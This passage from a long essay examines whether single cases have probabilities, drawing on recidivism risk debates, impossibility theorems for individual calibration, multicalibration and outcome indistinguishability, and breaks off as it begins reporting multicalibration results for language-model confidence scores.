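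Imrey and Dawid reply that the second range is meaningless. A sample of one person contains either no reoffenders or one, so its observed rate cannot be 0.35. The formula also relies on an approximation that fails in tiny samples. With a sample of one and a true risk of 20%, its supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. Even a formula that worked for one person would estimate the average risk in the category, because a smaller sample does not change what one is estimating.

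They also show that no better formula could fix this. Suppose everyone in one large population has a 60% risk of reoffending, while in another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population and follows each once, the probability of two reoffenders is 0.36, of one 0.48, and of none 0.16. Larger samples don't help, since a randomly chosen person reoffends with probability 0.6 in both populations. To tell the populations apart, the researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly and see whether each person's outcome was always the same. This is possible for migraines and epileptic seizures, but for violent crime it would require repeatedly releasing the same people to see whether they reoffend.

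Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) admitted in *Authors' reply*, a response to other critics, that their method was ad hoc. They argued that anyone who rejected their margins would have to accept that the true ones were "either unknown or incalculable," which they considered just as bad for the instruments. Later papers from the group used logistic regression, a standard way of modeling yes-or-no outcomes. Imrey and Dawid object that one of these papers borrowed a formula meant for continuous measurements. Another used data on only 90 offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended, and its intervals were actually for groups of people with the same score and would narrow with more data.

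Both sides accept that these data cannot supply a margin of error for a truly individual risk, but they disagree about whether a court needs one. Imrey and Dawid think it does not. No other kind of risk assessment can supply one either, including a psychiatrist's judgment, so a court that required it would have to reject them all. An instrument that separates high-risk groups from low-risk ones can still reduce violence overall, even if nobody can say which individuals benefited.

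*From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) uses an example to show how group data can guide a single decision. Two sisters, Kathy and Mary, inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether each penny drawn comes from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, Mary has seen 19 Denver pennies, so she will buy or sell for 17 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver. Kathy has heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily over the years, so she also uses the results from the other jars, and she would gladly buy at that price. Both sisters can price a single draw sensibly without a margin of error for the individual penny. Mossman took the numbers from the violence data, so by Hart and colleagues' reasoning the sisters should also give up.

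The example answers the claim that group data are useless for single cases, but it is an easy case. Someone mixes the jar and draws the pennies blindly, which makes them exchangeable for both sisters. A judge has met the offender and read the file, and so may know too much to use the group's frequency without adjusting it, like the assessor who hears that Karl is bright.

### Probabilities as the outputs of methods

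Dawid's account gives up objective individual risks but still relies on a person who bets. In September 2026, Benedikt Höltgen proposed removing the bettor too, in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method with two parts. The first is a way of reducing the situation to an abstraction x, a description of only some of its features. The second is a predictor p, a function that takes x and an event A and returns a number, p(x, A). Jolie's doctors presumably described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up the cancer rate for such women. A gambler who throws a 20-sided die ignores the croupier and the table, assumes that the die is symmetrical, and gets 1/20 for each face.

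Höltgen therefore thinks Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, provided she understood that it came from a model and that another model could have given a different number. Höltgen also thinks Hájek's proposal to make every probability conditional does not go far enough, because a description alone does not determine the number. Two insurers can describe John Smith as a consumptive Englishman aged 50, use different mortality tables, and get different probabilities.

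These numbers can be useful for decisions even if they are not facts about single events. Höltgen illustrates this with umbrellas. Suppose carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and having none on a wet day causes 3, so carrying one is better whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Over ten days with a forecast of 0.4, the expected annoyance is 6 units with an umbrella and 12 without. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on four of the ten days, and the actual totals are also 6 and 12, no matter which four days are wet. Höltgen proves a general version without assuming that single events have true probabilities: if predictions are calibrated on every set of events that matter equally to someone, the sum of their expected utilities equals the total utility they actually receive.

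This is also supposed to dissolve the reference class problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so one chooses a method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. That works well for repeated decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Jolie, however, had one decision to make, and Höltgen concedes that a few grave choices are too small a set to hope for calibration. A small average error over 500 cases is still evidence that a method will do well on further cases from the same population. If its forecasts were too high by 0.2 on average across a large population, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of that size would show an average error below 0.05. But Jolie belongs to many populations, and someone has to decide which one her case comes from.

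### What objective chance still has in its favor

Radioactive decay is the best case for objective chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the probability that a radium atom decays within a year is roughly 0.0004. This seems to be a fact about the atom, regardless of how anyone predicts its decay. Höltgen replies that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, and that no experiment can distinguish them from the others. But this shows only that the atom might have no chance strictly between 0 and 1, not that every probability depends on a model. Höltgen's stronger reply is that nobody could work out the quantum state of a tossed coin, let alone of a patient, so even if quantum chances exist, they are not the probabilities people use in ordinary life.

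Games of chance are a weaker case for objective probability, although gamblers agree about the odds. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the official odds, and used it successfully in casinos. The usual probabilities for a roulette wheel hold for people who ignore what Thorp and Shannon measured. Höltgen concludes that these probabilities seem objective only because most additional information doesn't change them.

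On Lewis's subtler view, chances are the probabilities given by the laws of the best scientific system, the one that best balances simplicity and strength. Lewis hoped that one system would turn out to be clearly best. Höltgen admits that the difference between the two views would blur if there were an objectively best predictor and we were willing to call its predictions true. Lewis's hope is reasonable for radium, but it is hard to see how the best system would contain a law about Karl's performance in Statistics.

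Defenders of propensities can also argue that frequencies are stable because the set-up has a tendency that causes them. Höltgen assumes that methods that have been calibrated will usually stay calibrated on similar cases, and says the account is not meant to solve the problem of induction. Propensities would give a reason for this assumption, but a tendency that we can detect only through the frequencies doesn't explain much about them.

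A harder case for Höltgen is a coin weighted to land heads nine times out of ten, which is tossed once, lands tails, and is then destroyed. A believer in chance can say that 0.9 was the right forecast and the toss was a fluke. On Höltgen's account there is no such chance to compare the forecast with, and judged by the outcome alone, 0.5 was a better forecast than 0.9. Höltgen's answer is to evaluate the forecasting method over many predictions, and a method that allows for the weighting will do better over many weighted coins. That is convincing for coins because it is fairly clear which other tosses belong in the test. For the gallium answer, it isn't clear which other answers belong, and a believer in chance has no way to find its chance of being correct either.

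## Why calibration for each single case cannot be guaranteed or verified

Suppose that the gallium answer, like every other answer a model gives, has a true probability of being correct. A forecaster could then be right about each answer's probability, and not only right on average. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved that, under fairly general assumptions, no one can build such a forecaster or recognize one by testing it. If someone can justify dropping one of those assumptions, the result may no longer apply.

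### A test that bad forecasters also pass

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, consider forecasts of a number, such as how far a patient's blood pressure will fall after they take a drug. Given an input x describing the patient, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible falls, in which a fall of at most y has probability h[x](y). If the distribution is right for this patient, the actual fall Y has a 50% chance of being below the forecast median, a 10% chance of being in the lowest tenth of the forecast, and so on. This means h[x](Y) is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ordinary calibration requires this on average over all patients, whereas individual calibration requires it at every x.

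A deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same input, can be individually calibrated only if it gives the true distribution for almost every patient. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on finite data can certify this if no input ever repeats (formally, if each input has probability zero). If a test passes a forecaster with probability κ, there is another possible world in which the test passes the same forecaster with probability at least κ, even though the forecaster is wrong about every patient.

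We construct this world by drawing one outcome for each possible patient from that patient's true distribution and fixing it permanently. Because a study enrolls each patient only once, its data have the same distribution whether the outcomes are drawn during the study or beforehand. The test therefore passes the forecaster with probability κ on average over all the ways of fixing the outcomes, so at least one way must give a probability of κ or more. In that world each patient has only one possible outcome, so for a given patient h[x](Y) is always the same number a, when it should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The error is the average distance between a and a uniformly distributed number, which is (a² + (1 − a)²)/2. This is at least 1/4 for every patient, which is large because the maximum is 1/2.

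The result also rules out any training method that guarantees individual calibration, because such a guarantee would amount to a test that certifies it. Data cannot establish that a forecaster is individually calibrated, but they can show that it is not, because a forecaster that is badly calibrated on average cannot be individually calibrated.

### One outcome per question

Zhao and colleagues leave outcomes with only two values, such as whether an answer is right or wrong, to future work because their definition needs a range of values. The gap remains for these outcomes, as a small example shows. A forecaster gives every answer a 0.7 probability of being right, and a developer tests it on ten questions from a vast pool, asking each question once. The forecaster passes if six, seven or eight answers are right. In the "chance world", every answer has a 0.7 probability of being right. In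 the "fixed world", the model's answers are certain to be right for a fixed 70% of the pool and certain to be wrong for the rest.

| | Chance world | Fixed world |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that an answer is right | 0.7 for every question | 1 for 70% of questions, 0 for 30% |
| Probability that the forecaster passes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Error of the 0.7 forecast | 0 for every question | 0.3 or 0.7 |

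Asking ten thousand questions would not help, just as larger samples could not distinguish Imrey and Dawid's two populations of offenders. In the fixed world, a forecaster is individually calibrated only if it never makes a mistake, like the perfect predictor in Hu's argument.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a general version for yes/no outcomes. Suppose a method gives an interval for each answer's probability of being right, and guarantees that 90% of its intervals contain the true probability, whatever the world is like. In the fixed world the true probabilities are 0 and 1, so 90% of the intervals must contain the actual outcome. Since the data look the same in the chance world, the intervals must be just as wide there. If every true probability is 0.7, their average length must be at least 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3), or about 0.83 out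 of a maximum of 1, however much data the method uses.

Repeated inputs would help distinguish the two worlds, because if the same question came up twice, the outcomes would differ 42% of the time in the chance world and never in the fixed one. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows how much repetition a method needs. With n cases, narrow intervals are possible only if nearly all cases come from a list of far fewer than n² distinct inputs, which for 1,000 cases means far fewer than a million. With 10,000 equally likely inputs, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 matching pairs, even though some 90% of the inputs would never appear. That much repetition may be realistic for a form with a few boxes to tick, but not for medical records, because two patients are always different, as *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) notes.

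### Ranges that hold for every patient

A forecaster could offer a range instead of a probability. For example, a doctor might predict that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg, and promise that such ranges are right 95% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* to distinguish a promise that holds on average across patients from one that holds for each patient.

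Split conformal prediction can guarantee, on average across patients, how often its ranges contain the true value. It fits a prediction rule to part of the data and records the size of the rule's errors on the rest. With 99 held-out patients, it extends the range on either side of each prediction by the 95th smallest error. If a new patient is exchangeable with those 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the range is right with probability 95%. But if 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right 95% of the time overall, because they are right for everyone else.

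Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) give a negative result about guarantees for each patient, which Barber and colleagues restate. If a method meets such a guarantee however the data are distributed, its ranges must have infinite average length at practically every input that does not repeat. The data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so without further assumptions the outcome could take any value, and the range must be unlimited to allow for all of them. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the equivalent prediction is "right or wrong", which is always true but gives the user no information.

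Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, that the ranges will be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, they would affect only 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this approach, and ranges that wide may be of little use. The reason is easiest to see when the rule and the outcomes are fixed, so that the patients with wrong ranges form a definite set. If that set contains between 0.5% and 10% of all patients, one can add other patients to reach 10%, and more than 5% of the resulting group will have wrong ranges.

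Vovk advised aiming for approximate validity at each input, given enough data. Researchers have largely followed this advice, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still lists the impossibility results as fundamental limits before turning to relaxed guarantees.

### Weather that defeats any fixed rule

All of these results concern cases drawn at random from a population. David Oakes did not assume random sampling and considered daily rain forecasts when the weather may follow any pattern. A deterministic forecaster cannot guarantee even ordinary calibration in that setting.

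Dawid asked in 1982 whether a forecaster's probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that they could not. A rainmaker who knows the forecaster's rule could set the chance of rain to x + 1/2 when the forecast x is at most 1/2, and to 1 − x when it is higher. It would then rain on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.2 and on 10% of the days with a forecast of 0.9. The chance of rain would never equal the forecast, so any forecast that came up often enough would turn out to be miscalibrated.

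V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, describes a simpler rainmaker, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Suppose the forecaster gives the probability of rain as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wet days out of n, the same rule that gave 76/102 after 75 heads in 100 tosses.

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
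| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.50 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.33 | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | rain |

It never rains on the days with a forecast of 0.5, and it always rains on the others, whose average forecast is 0.39. The gaps between forecast and frequency are 0.5 and 0.61. Over time, the lower forecasts rise slowly toward 0.5, but neither gap falls below 0.5.

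The argument works against every deterministic rule, because the rainmaker can calculate the forecast before choosing the weather. For example, if a forecaster noticed that the weather in the table alternates and switched to a rule that announces 0 and 1 on alternate days, the rainmaker would make it rain on the days with a forecast of 0 and keep the other days dry.

Real weather does not respond to forecasts as these sequences do, but Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that sequences on which a forecasting rule fails to be calibrated are typical. For any deterministic rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated form a meagre set, which is negligible in a standard topological sense. However, a meagre set can still be probable. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated with probability 1, even though the sequences on which it is calibrated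 form a meagre set. Belot's result therefore does not show that a sensible forecaster should expect to fail, but it is a problem for forecasters who are certain of their own calibration, as Dawid proved every consistent Bayesian must be.

### Assuming that similar cases are alike

In the fixed worlds from the earlier proofs, two patients whose ages differ by a day can have completely different outcomes for no reason. If we assume that similar inputs have similar probabilities, we can rule out such worlds and estimate a patient's probability from the most similar patients in the data.

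How well this works depends on the number of features, d. If the probability changes only gradually from one input to the next, Barber reports that the typical error with n cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)). Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 then requires 1,000 cases with one feature and a trillion with ten. A stronger smoothness assumption reduces the trillion to ten million. Less data may be enough if the features are so closely related that the cases vary in only a few ways.

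Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are usually hard to verify. The data that could not distinguish the chance world from the fixed one cannot show that probabilities change gradually either. With a language model, someone must also choose how to measure similarity between questions, which amounts to choosing a reference class. The Swahili question about gallium is close to an English question about the melting point of tin if subject matters most, and to a Swahili question about local history if language does.

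### Choosing forecasts at random

A forecaster can also defeat Oakes's rainmaker by choosing forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), and their theorem is the one behind the calibrated forecaster who knows no meteorology. The rainmaker may know the past and the forecaster's rule, including the odds of each forecast, but must decide the weather before the forecaster draws a forecast.

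Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day and announces either 0.49 or 0.51. The rainmaker can no longer keep the 0.51 days dry and the 0.49 days wet, because he doesn't know which number the forecaster will announce. In the long run it will rain about equally often on both kinds of day. If it rains half the time, each forecast is off by only 0.01. The rainmaker could make it rain more often, but the forecaster would see this in the record and raise both numbers.

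In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) uses game theory to prove that some strategy of this sort always works, an argument he first gave in 1995. If the rainmaker had to reveal his strategy in advance, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest value on a grid, and be nearly calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, revealing a strategy first is no disadvantage if both players may randomize. So the forecaster must have one randomized strategy that does as well against every rainmaker, even without knowing the rainmaker's strategy. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N, which means 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01.

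Belot notes that randomizing makes no difference if the rainmaker responds to the number actually announced, so the forecaster must keep that number secret until the rainmaker has acted. V'yugin adds that the possible numbers must get closer and closer together. If they stay at least 0.1 apart, a rainmaker who knows only the odds of each number being chosen can keep pushing the error back up to 0.025. The forecaster may need little randomness, though. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes an algorithm of Foster's that randomizes only between two nearby values. It also notes that deterministic forecasters can achieve "smooth" calibration, a weaker standard that does not sharply separate neighboring forecasts.

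An ignorant forecaster can pass other tests besides calibration. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) presents a more general theorem by Sandroni. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster giving the true probabilities would pass at least 95% of the time. For each such test, some randomized forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever sequence of rainy and dry days occurs. Passing therefore can't show that the forecaster knew the chance of rain on any particular day.

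For the same reason, nobody should read the random part of a forecast as information about that day. When the coin flip makes the forecast 0.51 instead of 0.49, the forecaster has learned nothing about the rain, and someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 would be choosing by coin flip.

### Individual calibration by lottery

Zhao and colleagues use randomness to achieve individual calibration. Their forecaster receives the patient's description and a random number r between 0 and 1. They train it to place the actual outcome at quantile r of its forecast, so that h[x, r](y) = r. The outcome should fall at the forecast median when r is 0.5 and at the 90th percentile when r is 0.9. Over many draws of r for one patient, the outcome's position in the forecast is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, as individual calibration requires. Because the randomness comes from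 the forecaster, one outcome per patient is enough to check the condition, so finite data can verify it.

This property alone is worth very little, because a forecaster can have it and still make useless forecasts. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe one that achieves it to any desired accuracy while ignoring the patient completely. To forecast a change in blood pressure, it could always give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 mmHg, and draw the center at random from another bell curve, equally wide, around zero. One forecast might center on a fall of 300 mmHg and the next on a rise of 800. If a patient's pressure falls by 12 mmHg, this result is below the forecast median in 50.5% of draws, and it is below each of the other forecast percentiles about as often as it should be.

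So they also train for sharpness, meaning forecasts concentrated near the actual outcome. The two goals trade off against each other. On data about community crime rates, putting more weight on individual calibration generally reduced the calibration error in the worst-calibrated group containing a fifth of the cases, but made the forecasts less sharp. In a simulation of a bank that approves credit, forecasters trained for individual calibration did better than ordinary ones when customers exploited the bank's mistakes, and worse when customers applied at random. These forecasters suit adversarial settings because nobody can predict the direction of their next error, and Foster and Vohra's forecaster suits them for much the same reason.

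But the guarantee covers many draws of r, and a patient normally sees only one forecast. Another draw could have produced a very different median. If the patient's outcome is practically certain, the true chance that it will exceed any announced median is close to 0% or 100%, not 50%. Averaging the draws would remove this randomness, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it would also remove the individual calibration.

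In their later paper, Zhao and Ermon offer compensation for wrong probabilities instead of trying to make each one right. Suppose Alice is considering a treatment that is worth $10 to her if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She can lock in this gain with a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the treatment works and receives $6 if it fails. She then ends up with $4 either way, so she doesn't need to know whether 50% was right for her. If the true probability is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average from her bet. But it makes bets with many people, and Zhao and Ermon prove that it can adjust its forecasts so that its average loss shrinks toward zero, even if some people try to exploit it. This works well when money can make up for a bad outcome, which is often not the case in medicine.

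### Unknown probabilities, or none

Zhao and colleagues assume a true distribution of outcomes at every input, and Barber assumes a true probability. In Zhao and Ermon's model, nature picks a hidden probability for each case. These impossibility results are about whether anyone can learn such probabilities, so they cannot show that the probabilities don't exist. That conclusion needs a separate argument, such as Dawid's.

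For someone who believes in individual probabilities, a confidence of 0.7 is exactly right in the chance world and wrong about every answer in the fixed world, and nobody can tell from one outcome per question which world is real. Someone who denies such probabilities can accept the same mathematics but thinks there is no true probability for the 0.7 to match. Oakes's argument is compatible with both views, because V'yugin's version of it needs only forecasts and weather. But the argument concerns groups of days and does not settle whether any single day has a probability.

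Even the "true" probabilities in these theorems are less specific to a single case than they sound because, like the grouping loss, they depend on which features of the case count. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, found the same dependence in sequences of forecasts. Two sequences that meet a sufficiently strict calibration standard must eventually agree, and Dawid was willing to call the agreed values objective, but those values depend on how much information the forecasts take into account.

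## Requiring calibration on more and more classes

The flat forecaster gave every answer about dates a confidence of 0.7 and was perfectly calibrated. Checking its calibration on well-known events would have shown that 0.7 was too low for them, because the model got 90% of those right. Each class on which a forecaster must be calibrated rules out some confidence values for the Suez Canal answer. With enough classes, two forecasters who use the same information must agree about nearly every case, but they can still differ about any particular one.

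### Four tests for a weather forecaster

Most attempts to define one person's risk start from the frequency in a group. Dawid also tries starting from the individual case. He lets a forecaster give each case any probability, then compares the forecasts with the outcomes in groups of cases. The cases need not resemble one another, and the comparison doesn't require true probabilities to exist.

Suppose it rains every other day. Dawid's weakest test, overall calibration, compares the average forecast with the share of wet days. A forecaster who says 70% every day fails, and one who says 50% every day passes. But a forecaster who gets every day backwards, saying 0% for each wet day and 100% for each dry one, also passes, because those forecasts average 50% too.

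The backwards forecaster fails the ordinary calibration test, which groups days by stated probability, because it rains on all of the 0% days and none of the 100% days. The 50% forecaster still passes, although anyone who had noticed the pattern could do better.

Subset calibration also requires forecasts to be calibrated on sets of days that a tester picks before seeing the weather. The 50% forecaster now fails, because the average forecast on odd days is still 50% but it rains on all of them. A forecaster who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry day passes all three tests.

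Less regular weather can defeat a tester who picks days in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides the weather for two days at a time, so that the second day of each pair repeats the first. On any long list of days picked in advance, it will rain about half the time, so the 50% forecaster passes again. Yet the forecaster could have used the first day's weather to predict the second day's with certainty.

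Dawid's strictest test, information-based calibration, lets the tester select days using anything the forecaster was allowed to take into account, which Dawid calls the information base. Dawid's example is selecting Tuesdays that follow two wet days. In the paired weather, the tester would select the second day of every pair that began wet. It rains on all of these days, so the 50% forecaster fails.

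A forecaster must pass this test on every set of days that a computer program could pick out using the information base. The wet days form such a set only if the information reveals in advance which days will be wet. Without this restriction, only perfect forecasts would pass, as in Hu's argument about calibration in every group.

### Agreement in the long run

Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only the information base and pass the strictest test. Suppose two forecasters with the same information base both issue valid forecasts, p_k and q_k for day k. Then

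p_k − q_k → 0 as k → ∞.

Dawid calls this result asymptotic identification. To see why it holds, suppose that the first forecaster's number was higher by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. Both numbers come from the shared information, so a tester can pick out those days. On those days each forecaster's average must approach the share of wet days, but the two averages stay at least 0.1 apart, so they cannot both do so. The same argument works for any gap, however small, and whichever forecaster's number is higher.

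Requiring calibration on groups therefore comes close to determining the forecasts for individuals. Suppose we know only which of the nine categories of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide an offender belongs to. The only valid forecast for him is then the reoffending rate in his category. If the category really is all the information there is, his individualized risk is also his individual risk.

However, the result concerns only the long run. A forecaster could replace the first thousand forecasts with zeros and the sequence would still be valid, just as reversing the first million tosses left von Mises's limit unchanged. Dawid concedes that the method therefore gives no definite risk for any single individual. The method also doesn't include a way to produce valid forecasts, and Oakes's rainmaker shows that no fixed rule can guarantee them. The cases must also form a single sequence, which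 is natural for days but not for Karl and the other students, who take many examinations many times. Different orderings of their results could lead to conflicting calibration requirements.

The valid numbers also depend on the information base. Suppose one forecaster uses only past rainfall and another also uses temperature and wind. On the days when the first says 40%, the second might say 20% half the time and 60% the other half. Both can be valid, since the second forecaster's numbers average 40% over those days. In the gallium example, an information base that records only the subject of each question gives 0.9, and one that records only the language gives 0.6.

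Because of this dependence, someone who believes that the weather is fully determined can still accept 40% as the valid forecast from rainfall records, even though complete information would move it to 0 or 100%. Dawid would ideally use the most detailed information available, but he notes that valid forecasts become harder to make as the detail grows. A forecaster may therefore prefer a few simple characteristics and accept blunter forecasts that are more likely to be valid.

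### Multicalibration

A developer has a finite test set and cannot check every set of cases that a program could pick out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, replace "every set" with a specified list of classes, each containing at least a minimum share of the population. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every class S on the list and every forecast v,

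|v − share of positive outcomes among members of S with forecast v| ≤ α,

where α is the permitted error. (Their definition uses true probabilities instead of observed outcomes, which makes little difference in large groups, and it excuses a share α of each class so that tiny groups don't count.)

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want the list to contain only classes that someone could identify before the outcomes are known. This excludes, for example, the people with a score of 0.8 who turn out not to have the outcome. The classes on the list may overlap, and there may be a great many. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 classes defined by the values of four features.

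A simple algorithm achieves multicalibration. It starts with any forecasts and looks for a class in which the cases given a particular forecast have a success rate that differs from that forecast. It shifts the forecast for those cases to match their success rate, then repeats the search until it finds no more mismatches.

For example, suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions and starts with a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. The list has three classes: all questions, chemistry questions and Swahili questions. The developer tolerates gaps of up to 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, and ignores groups of fewer than 50 answers.

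| Kind of question | Answers | Correct | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, chemistry | 250 | 84% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| English, other subjects | 450 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swahili, chemistry | 50 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Swahili, other subjects | 250 | 64% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Brier score** | | | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.176 |

At the start, the model is right on 75% of all questions and about 77% of chemistry questions, both close enough to its confidence of 0.8. It is right on only 60% of Swahili questions, so round 1 lowers the confidence on those questions to 0.6. Chemistry answers now have two confidence levels. Those at 0.8 are right 84% of the time, which is acceptable, but those at 0.6 are right only 40% of the time, so round 2 lowers their confidence to 0.4. The remaining gaps are all within 0.05, so the algorithm stops. Swahili chemistry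 was not on the list of classes, but the first correction separated it from the rest of chemistry.

Each correction lowers the Brier score. Moving a group's confidence c to its success rate m removes the calibration part of the group's score, (c − m)², and leaves the refinement part unchanged. If the group contains a share w of all answers, the overall Brier score falls by w(c − m)², which is 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 in round 1 and 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 in round 2. The process must stop because, with these settings, every correction lowers the score by more than 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125, and the score can't go below zero. If the score starts at 0.190, there can be fewer than 1,520 corrections. Multicalibration therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy, and a developer can apply it to the output of any model.

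But the algorithm corrected Swahili chemistry partly by luck. In the earlier example where a confidence of 0.8 was calibrated for both subjects and both languages, the algorithm would stop without changing anything, even though the model got only 70% of Swahili chemistry questions right. To find that failure, the developer would have to add Swahili chemistry to the list.

Adding classes requires little extra data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the data needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. Going from 20 features to 40 gives about 19 times as many four-feature classes but raises the bound by no more than about a quarter. The bound rises much faster as classes get smaller. It is about 11 million times as high when the smallest class contains one question in a million as when it contains 5% of the questions. Computing time can also be a problem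 because it grows in proportion to the number of classes, and standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no algorithm can avoid substantial growth in general.

The algorithm can also start to correct patterns that arose by chance if it keeps reusing the same data, because each correction changes which groups it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by adding noise and by revealing a group's success rate to the algorithm only when the current forecast is clearly wrong.

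### Forecasts that nobody can refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a closely related requirement to explain what a probability for one person could mean. It treats a predictor as a generator of imaginary outcomes. If the predictor gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years, the patient's imaginary outcome is decided by flipping a biased coin that gives survival with probability 0.7.

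A medical board receives a patient's file together with an outcome, which may be real or imaginary, and applies a test that either accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A on a specified list,

|Pr(A accepts, real outcomes) − Pr(A accepts, imaginary outcomes)| ≤ ε.

The tests include checks on classes. For the table above, one such test accepts an answer if it is both in Swahili and correct. It accepts 18% of the 1,000 real results. With the starting confidence of 0.8, it would accept 24% of the imaginary results on average, so it distinguishes real results from imaginary ones. After round 1, it accepts 18% of both.

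The standard a predictor must meet depends on what the board can see. If the board sees only files and outcomes, it is enough for the average forecast in each class to be right. If it also sees the forecast for each file, the requirement becomes essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues also consider boards that can request forecasts for any patient or read the predictor's code. Such a board can use the predictor's answers in calculations that would be too slow without them. This makes its tests much more powerful, and only predictors far more complex than the tests can pass some of them. Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the algorithm, not just see its past predictions.

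On this account, a patient's 70% is part of a model that no test on the list can refute. It need not be close to the patient's true probability, if there is one. Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and the rest certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell which are which. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, even though it is wrong by 0.5 for each patient. Dwork and colleagues accept this, and say their method can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

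New information can make those errors visible. A file can identify a person uniquely and still lack the relevant facts. A genome, for example, identifies almost everyone but does not determine who will repay a loan. If doctors add a blood test that separates the survivors from the others, the forecast of 0.5 will fail new calibration checks, and the predictor can be corrected from there. Dwork and colleagues prove that only a limited number of such additions can lead to large improvements, because each such improvement brings the forecasts substantially closer to the true probabilities.

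The finite version still allows the freedom that Dawid found in choosing a single forecast. Suppose the gallium question is one of a million equally likely questions, and a board sees each question, its outcome and its forecast. Changing only the gallium forecast, even from 0.4 to 1, can alter the difference between the two acceptance rates by at most two in a million. Unless the predictor was already close to failing, it will pass with either forecast. The tests justify the collection of forecasts as a whole, so someone who asks only about gallium can rely on them only by treating that forecast as typical of the collection.

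### Choosing classes for language models

Medical and financial records list age, sex and income, but questions to a chatbot come with no such labels, so developers have to create the classes themselves. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for US state capitals and for academic citations for theorems. Its confidence could be too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet calibrated overall.

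They created classes in two ways. First, they converted the questions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and clustered the questions using the embeddings and the model's confidence. Second, they had a language model devise overlapping categories, such as subjects, and assign each question to them. Clusters require no labels, while categories are easier for people to understand but take extra computation for every new question.

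Detommaso and colleagues tested four fairly small open models on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether its answer was true or false, and used the relative probability of "True" as the starting confidence. They fitted corrections to these scores on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models, with clusters as the classes. "Single adjustment" is an ordinary calibration method that applies the same formula to every score, whatever its class.

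| Question set | Uncorrected | Single adjustment | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
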